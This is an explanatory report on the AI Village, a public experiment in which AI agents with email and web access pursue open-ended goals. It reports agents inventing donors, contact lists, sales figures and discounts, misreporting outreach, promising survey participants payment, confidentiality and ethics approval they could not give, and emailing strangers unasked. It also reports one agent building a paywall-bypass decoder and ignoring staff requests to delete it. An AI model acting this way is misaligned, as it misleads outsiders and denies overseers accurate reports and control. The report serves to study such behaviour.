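# The AI Village: what its agents sent to people outside the experiment, and how the rules on contact changed

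## What the AI Village is and how its agents run

The AI Village, or Agent Village, is a public experiment in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers pursue open-ended goals over days or weeks. Each model has its own computer, an email account and access to the web. The US nonprofit Sage has run the experiment since April 2025 through AI Digest, its project for explaining AI capabilities to the public. The models work as agents, which means that software calls each model in a loop, and each time the model chooses an action and receives the result. Their goals have included raising money for charity, selling merchandise, playing chess and reducing global poverty. Anyone can watch them on the Village's website.

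Because the agents work on the open internet, some of what they do reaches people who never agreed to take part. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Shoshannah Tekofsky, February 2026), the organizers' review of the year, reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in autumn 2025 to promote two of their projects, and that most of these emails contained invented claims. In December 2025, agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, who did not welcome them. The organizers at first set no limit on such contact. They later told the agents not to write to strangers unasked, and in 2026 they began to approve or refuse each proposed contact.

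### Who runs it, and how it has grown

AI Digest started in October 2023 as a website of interactive explainers. Its June 2025 funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, lists three staff: Adam Binksmith, the director of Sage; Zak Miller, who led the work on the Village; and Tekofsky, who wrote many of the reports on it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given AI Digest $550,000 the year before. The programmer Simon Willison, who looked into the December emails, describes Sage as loosely affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

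The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the whole process. Sage tried the format with four agents and gave them a shared goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money for it as they could. Two agents ran on Anthropic's models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two on OpenAI's (o1 and GPT-4o). Kokotajlo now advises the project and gave it $100,000.

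Sources differ by a day on when the AI Village began. Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) gives 1 April 2025, while AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the page where researchers request the transcripts, starts the Village's day count on 2 April. The count includes every calendar day, so Day 268 is 25 December 2025, although the agents normally run only on weekdays. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that the Village had run four hours a day for 435 days, but that number includes weekends.

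The organizers add an agent whenever a leading developer releases a new frontier model, and they rarely remove one. Grok 4 left because it could not use the tools, and o3 left after months of spreading false information to the other agents. The most recent figures for the Village's size come from Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (August 2026). Kozobarich is an outside observer, though the organizers have published a guest post by her. She counted 27 agents running eight hours a day, which makes 216 hours of agent work per weekday, up from eight at the start.

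The Village's current cost is uncertain. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a paper on testing AI in real settings, lists it at about $50,000 a year. AI Digest had budgeted the same sum in June 2025 for model use in the Village and its other demonstrations, so the paper's figure is probably a year out of date. In June 2026, before the organizers doubled the Village's hours, Binksmith put computing and infrastructure at roughly $10,000 a month. By late July, the copy of Binksmith's text on the AI Village newsletter's site gave the new eight-hour day but still included the old cost and a reference to 20 hours a week. The current cost is presumably higher. None of these sums covers salaries.

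| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | $50,000 a year (budget, shared with other demonstrations) | Tekofsky; AI Digest |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | no figure | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | no figure | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | about $10,000 a month | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | no figure | Kozobarich |

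### How an agent acts

The models are the same ones the public uses in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They take in text and images and output text, so they cannot click on anything on their own. The software around each model, called a scaffold, turns its text into actions. Binksmith describes the cycle as follows.

1. The Village's server sends the model a prompt. It contains the organizers' description of the agent's situation and tools, the current goal, the agent's memory, recent messages in the group chat, and the agent's own latest actions with the reasoning that went with them.
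2. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool and its details: type this text, click at these coordinates, run this command, send this message to the chat.
3. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer and takes a screenshot.
4. The server sends a new prompt that includes the screenshot, and the model chooses again.

To send an email through Gmail's web page, an agent has to open a draft, fill in an address, write the text and press the send button. The server executes each step just as it would execute a move in a game. The basic cycle includes no check before a click that will reach a stranger, so any such check has to come from the agent's instructions or from an extra tool.

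Nearly all agents run on the same scaffold, with small differences. Gemini models get extra reminders, such as never to click and type in the same reply. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works only through text commands and sends email with a script the organizers wrote for it. The agents talk in a group chat, which the organizers usually split into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

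### Memory, and why errors stay in it

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and hours of clicks and chat would exceed that limit. The scaffold therefore prompts the agent to use a tool named "consolidate" after every 40 actions. The agent writes a note of what to keep from the current session, the scaffold adds the note to the end of the agent's memory, and a new session begins with the longer memory in the prompt. Once the memory passes a certain length, the scaffold prompts the agent to shorten it without losing most of it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, and an agent that the organizers retire can return months later with its memory intact.

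Agents lose information when they rewrite their notes. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never post there again. Kozobarich considers it harder to detect when an agent keeps a conclusion in its notes but drops the doubt that went with it. During a session, the agent can still compare a statement with the log of its actions. After a few rewrites, only a line such as "I verified before reporting" remains, and the agent treats it as settled fact in the next session. No step in the cycle checks old notes against the screenshots.

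Tekofsky gives an example from the merchandise competition of summer 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing the buttons it tried to click and recorded the misses in its memory as software faults. Those entries appeared in every later prompt, so it treated further misclicks as more faults, and it spent most of two weeks unable to list a single product. Kozobarich describes a game with secret saboteurs in which the agents voted out one that had suffered a technical failure. An organizer explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one noted in its memory that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

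Errors also pass between agents, since each one reads the others' messages and may copy them into its own notes. Agents can use a search tool to look up facts they have forgotten. An agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another model answers it from the chat transcript for those days, so the answer can repeat a false report that an agent posted.

### Goals, steering and the viewers' chat

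The organizers set a goal by posting a kickoff message in the group chat, and they repeat the goal in each agent's standing instructions. Tekofsky counts 16 goals between April and December 2025, each with 20 to 80 hours of running time. By mid-2026 the organizers usually set a new one every Monday. Most goals are collaborative, but the organizers also hold competitions, and at regular intervals they let the agents choose their own goals. AI Digest's published timeline gives each goal in one line, such as "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" or "Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle". Goals like these leave the method to the agents, who turned to mass email in both cases.

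After the kickoff, the organizers intervene little. Binksmith says they send one to four steering messages a week, in which the agents run for 20 hours. They step in when the scaffold breaks, when an agent is understandably confused about its tools, and sometimes when the agents have wandered far from the goal. At other times they let the agents wander to see where they end up. *Open-World Evaluations* classifies the human role in the Village as "setup-only", which is roughly accurate for 2026 but wrong for the first months.

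In those months any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, gave them errands and sometimes trolled them. One visitor asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, another suggested an OnlyFans page, and the organizers had to introduce moderation earlier than planned. Binksmith argues that the help was useful at the time because the first agents were so bad at using a computer and deciding what to do that they got nowhere alone. As better models arrived, the organizers closed the chat to viewers to see what the agents would do without help.

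It is unclear exactly when they closed the chat. Binksmith gives August 2025. Tekofsky places the closure midway through the merchandise competition, which ran from 26 June to mid-July, and describes July to September as a period without humans in the chat. The transcripts are timestamped and mark human messages separately, so a researcher with access could settle the date. By either account, the chat had been closed for weeks when the agents began their email campaigns in October, and Tekofsky states that both the false claims and the December emails came about without human prompting. People can still influence the agents by emailing them, but Binksmith says such emails are infrequent and the agents often do not read them.

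### The records and how far to trust them

The Village's website lets anyone replay past sessions, including the chat and the agents' reasoning and memories, and link to a particular moment. The replays are the best public evidence about a single disputed message, but there is too much material to read through. The first season alone produced 60 hours of footage on five channels, and even the organizers relied on automatic summaries to find patterns in it.

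The timeline also uses such summaries, with a short account of each goal. Each account carries a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it and that it may contain inaccuracies. AI Digest says one reason for the errors is that the summarizing model is not given what happens inside the agents' computer sessions. The model relies largely on what agents reported in the chat, but agents send their emails from inside those sessions. A timeline entry is therefore a good guide to dates but a weak source for how many emails an agent sent, what the emails contained or whether they arrived.

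The organizers' own posts are more careful, and they include admissions that reflect badly on the project. But the people writing them run the experiment and raise money for it, and the posts are selective. Binksmith concedes that the team does not look into or notice a great deal. The posts can also come late. The archive of the AI Village newsletter has nothing between 21 November 2025 and 2 February 2026, a gap that covers the whole thank-you email affair.

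In June 2026 the organizers opened the full data to researchers. It holds about 1.14 million computer actions with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. The organizers update it roughly every week and review each access request by hand. Users must agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify the people who appear in it. AI Digest warns users that agents misreport what happened and advises them to check agents' accounts against the screenshots.

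The release omits the exact prompts, and the scaffold's code is not public, which makes it harder to explain changes in the agents' behavior. A dated changelog lists edits to the instructions and tools. Without it, a reader could easily mistake the effect of a new instruction for a change in the agents. AI Digest has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for work on the data, according to its *Interactive AI explainers* page. It also publishes analyses by outsiders.

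### Existence proofs, not measurements

The organizers do not present the Village as a controlled experiment. Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs, meaning they show that an agent can do something but not how often it would. Each model has only one running instance with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from the notes that instance has accumulated. A fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might never have started blaming the software for its misclicks. The agents also affect one another, and a strong model can lose hours because of a weaker one's mistake. Binksmith told *Shaastra* that running the Village is "like creating an ecosystem that an anthropologist can go into and study".

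Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 in grants to the project, made the same point more bluntly. He wrote under AI Digest's application that it was unclear what to learn from the Village, because the effective sample was tiny and he did not know how far to trust the setup. The organizers have since tried once to address the doubt about the setup, by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 on a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This is some evidence that the Village's software does not generally hold the models back much, but the comparison covered only two agents, judged by eye, and did not examine how they treated the people they wrote to.

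## The computers, accounts and web access the agents were given

Each agent in the Village gets a computer, an email account and logins for shared tools. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Adam Binksmith's explanation of why the agents have email. Binksmith wrote that the organizers want to understand how well agents perform at real-world tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organizing an in-person event. This requires letting the agents interact with the real world, so the organizers give each one a Google Workspace account.

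The argument is sound for tasks of that kind. With a simulated inbox, the organizers could test whether an agent can write a sensible request to a venue, but not whether the venue would answer or anyone would come to the event. The drawback is that real accounts expose strangers to the agents' mistakes. If an agent misreads its task or invents a fact, the error can reach someone who has never heard of the experiment and has to work out what the message is about.

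### A computer and the open web

The computers run Linux, and the agents may install any program on them. Binksmith says that an agent can, in principle, do anything a person can do at a computer, and that the organizers want to see what agents are capable of, what they tend to do and how they treat one another in as many real settings as possible.

An agent with a browser can reach people even without an account. AI Digest's *Holiday*, the timeline entry for a week without a set goal in June 2025, describes the agents trying to play one another on the chess site Lichess. Whenever Claude Opus 4 created a link to a game, a stranger joined before Gemini 2.5 Pro could. The agents also found Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish a page without signing up. In the merchandise competition that followed, Claude Opus 4 used Telegraph to post many promotional articles.

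Because agents can write and install software, they can build tools that the organizers would not have given them. In autumn 2026 the agent Kimi K3 wrote a decoder to get past paywalls. On 3 November a staff member asked it to delete the decoder. By 6 November staff had contacted it four times about the paywalled sites. AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, a summary of the Village's work from July to November 2026, records no reply.

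### Google accounts

The organizers give each agent an account on Google Workspace, the business version of Google's services, when it joins. The account includes Gmail, shared documents and online forms. With Gmail, an agent can write to anyone whose address it can find or guess.

An agent can also use the account to join other services, because many websites let people "Sign in with Google" instead of creating a new login. Binksmith mentions agents that joined Substack, Twitter and Printful, a company that prints and ships merchandise to order. With one account, an agent can gain newsletter subscribers, a public feed and paying customers. Because the organizers do not have to set up each service in advance, they can observe which ones an agent chooses, but they cannot know beforehand whom it will reach.

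### How an agent sends an email, and what the recipient sees

Most agents use Gmail's ordinary web page. Willison reconstructed the email to Rob Pike from the Village's logs, which show how laborious this is. Claude Opus 4.5 needed four computer sessions:

1. It typed the address, and the session ended.
2. It added the subject line.
3. It entered the text with xdotool, a program that imitates a keyboard and mouse, but did not check on a screenshot that the text had appeared.
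4. It pressed the send button.

About six minutes passed between the agent's first report to the other agents and its last. It then went through a checklist that the agents called "Law M", confirming that Gmail had shown its "Message sent" notice, that the number of emails in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, and that the new email was at the top. GPT-5.2 made a similar check after sending a thank-you note to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches programming to researchers, opening the email's header to confirm the full address. None of these checks covered whether the recipient would want the email.

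DeepSeek-V3.2 uses its email script instead of clicking, but it sometimes has to ask another agent for help with tasks that require a mouse.

The email in Pike's inbox showed its sender as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", with the address claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. It closed with the model's name, the words "AI Village" and the address of the Village's web page. Below that was a notice that the recipient was interacting with an AI system, that conversations with it go online by default, and that people should not share anything they want to keep private. GPT-5.2's note had a sender name and address of the same form. The Village was still using such addresses in November 2026, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, a profile of another agent.

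The labels make it clear that a machine wrote the email, so a recipient can decide at once to ignore it. They are less clear about who is responsible. The email to Pike didn't name Sage or anyone who worked there, and some people who saw it blamed Anthropic. A recipient who replies without reading to the bottom will also miss the warning that their reply may become public.

On other platforms, whether an agent is labelled as a machine depends on the account. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the account name of Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) identifies the commenter as a machine. Readers gave at least one of its comments a negative score.

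### GitHub, and web hosting from June 2026

Each agent also has an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. The accounts belong to a shared GitHub organization where the agents keep their projects. This lets several agents work on the same files, and an agent that has lost something from its memory may come across it again in a project.

GitHub also gives agents a way to contact programmers. Any user can open an "issue", a public message attached to a project, and the project's maintainers normally receive a notification. In March 2026 the organizers asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the Village. AI Digest reports that within half an hour they had opened more than 20 issues on outside projects. Although the goal concerned other agents, the maintainers who handle such messages are usually people. Public records of code contributions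 also often contain the contributors' email addresses, which agents can use to write to them directly.

Until June 2026 the agents' websites were mostly static, so visitors could read the pages but not leave anything on them. The agents published some of these sites through GitHub. In October 2025 five agents also managed to use Netlify, an outside hosting service, on their own.

On 10 June 2026, Binksmith gave the agents access to hosting from the internet company Cloudflare. They could write small programs that run on Cloudflare's servers whenever someone visits a site, store what visitors send in databases, and claim addresses under the domain aivillage.dev. The agents put 13 services online in under 90 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. One was a public guestbook. Another, the Artifact Wall, let guests post short texts to a projected page at the agents' event in San Francisco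 three days later.

Binksmith's FAQ mentions that the hosting is for websites with databases, but doesn't explain why the agents were given it. The timing suggests a practical reason, since some of the agents were preparing that event. The hosting also let the organizers watch how agents deal with visitors who write back.

People choose to visit a website, so a guestbook imposes much less on them than an unsolicited email does, but the agents have to deal with whatever visitors post. Guests added 13 entries to the Artifact Wall, but outside promoters had posted spam there before the event. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had hidden the test entries, was paused when another agent noticed the spam, so Gemini 3.1 Pro found the moderation key and hid the spam itself.

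### Publishing and answering readers: the Substack goal

The agents used much of this access at once for the blogging goal, which ran from 17 to 28 November 2025. Binksmith asked each agent to start a blog on Substack, a newsletter platform, and build an audience. The kickoff message encouraged them to write posts responding to other bloggers and to join "a scene".

Most agents had trouble signing up for Substack. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) lists CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs), verification steps that kept repeating, and missing sign-in buttons. Seven agents still published a first post on the opening day. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about consciousness, GPT-5.1 about measurement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the failures of the platforms it was using.

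The blogs attracted real readers, and some of their exchanges with the agents went well. Several readers debated with the agents whether a language model has any continuity from one output to the next. One reader made a memorial poem out of text characters for o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were about to leave the Village. Claude Opus 4.5, which joined in the second week, answered comments and private messages, but replied to one comment twice because it didn't remember its first answer. These readers had sought out the blogs and could stop reading at any time.

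Claude Haiku 4.5 sought a wider audience by leading a campaign to post comments on outside blogs about data analysis. The comments all told the same story of a dashboard that had shown one visitor when there had been 121. The agents reported 50 placements and a 100% success rate. Those figures deserve caution because AI Digest's account also says that every major platform required a login and many comment sections were closed. The kickoff message had asked the agents to engage with other bloggers, but the people who ran those blogs had not invited the comments and had to decide whether to keep them.

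### What limited the agents' reach

Before the organizers made any rule about contact, the main limits on the agents' contact with outsiders were websites' defenses and the agents' incompetence. CAPTCHAs were a frequent obstacle. In September 2025 they held up recruitment for a survey, and the agents collected only 39 of the 126 responses they needed. GPT-5 never got past the CAPTCHA on Lichess.

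Some platforms closed agents' accounts. In June 2025, during the same free week as the chess games, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get its clicks to register or log in to its Google account. On 24 June it tweeted at Google for help and included its password in the tweet. Its Twitter account was suspended immediately. Claude Opus 4 emailed the organizers' help address, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted on Gemini's behalf. Gemini eventually searched Firefox's source code and got its computer working again by switching off a graphics setting.

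Gemini later said it had reasoned that "by providing the password, I would prove I was the legitimate owner", though a model's account of its reasons after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. The password belonged to the account that gave Gemini its email and its logins on other sites, so anyone who saw the tweet could have tried to log in to the account and write to people in the agent's name. AI Digest does not report that anyone did.

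Clumsiness also limited the agents, though less visibly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other agents blamed the software for their own misclicks. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents found in one week of September 2025 that 48% of the "bugs" they had reported could not be reproduced. Some faults were real, though. AI Digest concludes in its profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the agent's trouble with typing and browsers was genuine.

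An agent that cannot use one channel may find another. During the merchandise competition, Gemini could not get Gmail to work, so it could not report its problems to the organizers. Instead, it posted a public plea for help on Telegraph, hoping that someone connected with the Village would see it. Carrigan quotes the plea in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. The organizers later repaired Gemini's computer and talked with the agent, as AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts.

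The agents often invented the email addresses they wrote to, which accidentally spared many strangers from being contacted. While planning an event in spring 2025, the agents relied on a 93-person email list that did not exist. In the outreach campaigns that autumn, Claude agents made up most of the addresses they wrote to. An agent can count an email to an invented address as sent even though no one receives it, so the number of emails overstates how many people the agents reached.

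Platforms still blocked the agents after the models improved. In 2026 Reddit, Hacker News and the games site itch.io all blocked GPT-5.5, which was looking for players for a daily puzzle. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* reports that the agent refused to get around the blocks and documented them instead. Twitter suspended Gemini 3.1 Pro's account when it had about 145 followers, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The agent later posted on Twitter again, presumably after regaining the account or opening another, and on 3 November 2026 an organizer asked it to stop because its messages had become repetitive.

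Email had fewer such barriers. The organizers had already created the accounts, and agents did not have to pass a new test before each message. Spam filters could still catch a message after it was sent, and in July 2026 some emails to researchers ended up in quarantine. During the poverty goal of October 2025, the agents emailed more than 50 NGOs after their attempt to promote their work on Reddit was blocked.

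## Goals in 2025 that required reaching people: fundraising, an event, shops and a survey

Before the email campaigns of October 2025, the agents had worked on four goals that required them to find donors, guests, customers and research participants. The table gives each goal in the organizers' words, with dates and running hours from AI Digest's timeline.

| Goal | Dates in 2025 | Running time | Result |
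|---|---|---|---|
| "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it" | 2 April–9 May | 66 hours | $1,984 |
| "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person" | 16 May–18 June | 48 hours | about 23 guests |
| "Create your own merch store. Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" | 26 June–15 July | 31 hours | $255 profit across four shops |
| "Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment" | 8–19 September | 36 hours | 39 responses |

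Each of the first three goals mentions something that can be counted, either dollars, guests or profit. The fourth goal, to run an experiment, has no number in its wording, so the agents calculated that they needed 126 participants. The wording of the four goals doesn't limit whom the agents may contact, how often, or what they may tell people.

### The fundraiser

The agents chose Helen Keller International, a charity that runs a vitamin A program, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a donation page on the fundraising site JustGiving. They later opened a second JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, where they wrote that restrictions on cross-border donations kept supporters in the EU from giving to the first charity. The Helen Keller page raised $1,481 and the Malaria Consortium page $503. AI Digest's *o1*, a profile of one agent, reproduces its memory from mid-April, two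 weeks into the goal, when the agents had raised $400 towards a target of $7,000.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the promotion. Tekofsky credits it with an active Twitter account, a public question-and-answer session, a press release and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The agents assigned Reddit to o1, which commented on other people's threads to build up "karma", the site's reputation score, so that it could later post about the fundraiser. Reddit suspended it as a bot before it could. o1 also spent six days trying to email the press release to news outlets. When it tried to email the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, it reported that Gmail kept treating the subject line as part of the address, and it ended the session without sending anything.

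Claude 3.7 Sonnet had less trouble with Gmail, but it did not notice when it lacked information it needed for an email. It decided to thank the donors, because thank-you messages are known to bring in more donations. It wrote the full email and then made up an address. A human had to tell it that the address was not real and that debugging would not get the message delivered.

o1 invented donors as well. When Binksmith asked about the "major donors" in its fundraising strategy, it described three philanthropists and a family foundation with an interest in global health. When people doubted this, it replied that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny" who they were. None of them existed. Binksmith knew enough about the project to be suspicious, but a journalist or a possible donor would have had less reason to doubt the story.

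Viewers in the chat corrected some of these mistakes but caused other delays, for example by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to program an arcade game and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) names the people watching the agents as the main source of the 2025 donations. One viewer had offered to match donations at 200%, up to $60. Tekofsky doesn't break down the donations by channel, so it is unclear how much the tweets or the press release brought in. The $1,984 raised is better evidence that an audience liked a new kind of experiment than that the agents could persuade strangers to give.

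### The event in Dolores Park

The agents chose the second goal themselves, with some steering. They first wanted to write an interactive story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organizers hinted that a team of frontier models could be more ambitious, and the agents took up a suggestion from Twitter to also hold an event for 100 people. They finished the story, *Resonance*, within hours, but still needed a venue, guests and someone to read it aloud.

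o3 led the search for a venue and invented a budget for it. Binksmith, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, put the imaginary sum at $2,000 and recalled the agents ranking expensive venues in spreadsheets by wheelchair access and audio equipment. For all this work, they wrote to very few places. Over 26 days o3 sent one email to a venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet three and Claude Opus 4 four. Sonnet got as far as negotiating with one venue before it learned that the price was $7,500. Whoever answered for the venue had been dealing with a customer that had no money at all.

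A viewer suggested that venues were ignoring the emails because a message signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looked like spam. The agents responded by giving themselves human names. Sonnet became Claude Sinclair and o3 became Olivia Zhao. A human name might well have brought more replies, but only because recipients would not have known they were writing to a machine. It is unclear whether any venue received an email under one of these names. Sonnet signed with its model name when it wrote to a volunteer in June.

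According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, Binksmith told the agents on 10 June to stop looking for venues, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people, which hurt the agents' publicity. When o3 told Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with 93 in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts, although several people in the chat told them that the list had never existed. o3 even reported checksums, which are values computed from a file's contents, for files that were not there. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours, about a sixth of its time for the whole goal.

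Some of the agents tried to rebuild the list from whatever addresses they could find. Opus 4 searched its own mailbox and listed the other agents and the organizers' help desk. Sonnet did much the same but included three venues it had written to, and o3 eventually added media outlets in San Francisco. The agents had started with a count of contacts and were now looking for enough people to match it. None of the venues or media outlets had asked to hear about the event.

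The agents also failed to notice that some people wanted to come. They had created several sign-up forms, but the links they shared were incomplete and led to error pages until viewers taught them to paste a link instead of retyping it from memory. The agents also believed that they had received sign-ups and lost them. Binksmith wrote on 13 June that this was "categorically" incorrect, and that one agent had hallucinated the responses and all of them had recorded the error in their memories. Three days later, Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups.

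The organizers provided someone to livestream the event but left the agents to find a host. Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Sonnet had already asked on Twitter, where it had more than 400 followers, and found Larissa Schiavo. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* describes the experience from outside the experiment.

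Sonnet answered Schiavo's offer within 15 minutes and explained the place, the time and what she would have to do. When she did not reply at once, the agents listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered sending an urgent follow-up. She then sent three emails and heard nothing, because the agents had stopped running for the day. She did not know that they ran only at certain hours. The slides reached her at 6:08 p.m. on 18 June, 52 minutes before the event was due to start. Schiavo took the request in good humor, but she had agreed to stand in front of strangers in a park without knowing whether the material would arrive.

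AI Digest counted 23 guests, though its machine-written summary of the goal gives about 25. Schiavo writes that they were mostly people she knew, along with others interested in AI safety, though one guest said they had flown in from Austin. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the agents' publicity from that of her own circle. When the first vote led to a slide that made no sense, the agents corrected the story while the audience waited. The people at the venues had seen only the agents' failed attempts, but Binksmith observed afterwards that the guests mostly saw the finished result and none of the failures behind it.

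### The merch shops

For the third goal, four agents competed, each opening its own online shop. Binksmith let them use his details for the identity checks. On 16 July he reviewed their Printful accounts and posted the final figures, which AI Digest reproduces.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
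| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

These figures are more reliable than those in AI Digest's machine-written summary, *Create your own merch store*, which gives Opus 40 orders, o3 none and Gemini no products. The summary's errors came from the agents. Opus had misread Printful's display, and o3 and Gemini had apparently not looked at their order pages for some time. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the human editors add that Gemini had a shop 13 days before the end and uploaded its T-shirt with five days left.

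Opus won after the most prolific publicity campaign, which included more than 25 articles on Telegraph. In one, it said that 47% of orders came between 5:42 and 7:51 p.m. In another, it urged readers to place order number 20, and in a third it reported nine orders in a single hour and warned that the offer could end at any second. Opus did not know how many orders it had, so its sales statistics were unreliable.

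The articles also advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, the agent had noticed what looked like oddities in its prices and built the campaign on them, but the discount did not exist. o3, a competitor, tried the checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. Opus then presented the exposure as part of the mystery. Binksmith had asked Opus to drop a "dark overlord" persona that a viewer had suggested, but AI Digest's two accounts don't mention staff, or anyone else besides o3, correcting the discount claims.

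There is only thin evidence that publishing so many articles won the competition, although AI Digest's summary credits them, along with a surge of early customers. No one traced a sale to an article, and Tekofsky notes that Village viewers were often the agents' customers. Those viewers could find the shops without Telegraph. o3 sold as many items as Sonnet while believing that it had sold none.

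Sonnet relied on low prices and tried to interest influencers in its Japanese-themed designs. Its emails bounced because it had sent them to a domain that did not exist, and its advertising campaign never started. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that Sonnet nevertheless reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google landing pages for the shop. A fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

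The viewers had misled the agents too. In the first days, they filled the chat with invented news of booming demand for squirrels, bears and goldfish, and Gemini dropped its own design to draw a Japanese bear. The organizers later closed the chat to viewers.

After the contest, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. The agents had not realized that they had to select each size separately in Printful. One customer had bought a shirt they couldn't wear because it came only in extra-small. Opus tried to fix one of its shirts but at first offered it only in 5XL. The harm was small, and the buyers knew they were buying from an experiment, but it cost them money, unlike a bad headline on Telegraph.

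### The human-subjects experiment

In September the organizers asked the agents to study people. Six agents worked on the goal: GPT-5, o3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1. They decided to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations.

AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design with three factors, two with three versions each and one with two. This gave 18 combinations, each a separate experimental condition. Each condition had five scenarios, so the agents needed 90 different texts. Opus 4.1's target of 126 participants would have put seven people in each condition. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky calls the original design good, even too good, because the agents had neither the money nor the bodies to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned in-person sessions with rooms, time slots and staff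 that did not exist.

The plans also made promises to participants that the agents could not keep. Some were in a form that Sonnet drafted for screening volunteers. Others were in a separate survey by GPT-5, which promised payment and referred to an ethics review board. The agents had no budget for payments, and no board had reviewed the study. They could not offer confidentiality either, because the Village publishes what its agents do. Tekofsky suggests that the agents misjudged what they could carry out partly because the researchers in their training data can do things the agents cannot. That would also explain the promises, because university studies routinely offer payment and confidentiality and cite ethics approval, and a model that imitates their forms will copy these statements.

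The organizers stepped in during the planning and again during recruitment. On 11 September Zak Miller told the agents to stop documenting software faults and start on an experiment they could run with a computer and an internet connection. The agents replaced the in-person study with an online survey. Opus 4.1 built it on Typeform, a survey service, and Miller paid for an upgrade on 15 September because the free version allowed only ten responses. The next day he pointed out that the agents were still promising confidentiality even though the experiment was public. They replaced the promise in their materials with a warning that anyone could see the responses.

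Tekofsky says that the team sent three messages in September to keep the agents from misleading participants about money, confidentiality and ethics approval. The organizers suggested a design without these elements and reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers to find volunteers. This is the earliest clear case of the organizers limiting what agents could tell outsiders, who might have decided to take part because of a false statement. In May Binksmith had told another agent, o4-mini, to stop making things up, but he said this was because it would confuse the viewers and the other agents.

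Each of the promises could have affected that decision. A volunteer might give up time for a payment that would never come, or answer a personal question frankly, believing the answer would stay private. People who read that a study has ethics approval take it to mean that someone independent has already checked for such problems, so they have less reason to check for themselves. A correction after the survey closed could not have undone any of this.

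GPT-5's version did no damage because the agent never shared it. It is less clear whether anyone read the promise of confidentiality before Miller objected, since neither Tekofsky nor AI Digest says when the first outside response came in. Miller objected a day after paying for the larger survey, when the agents had already prepared their materials.

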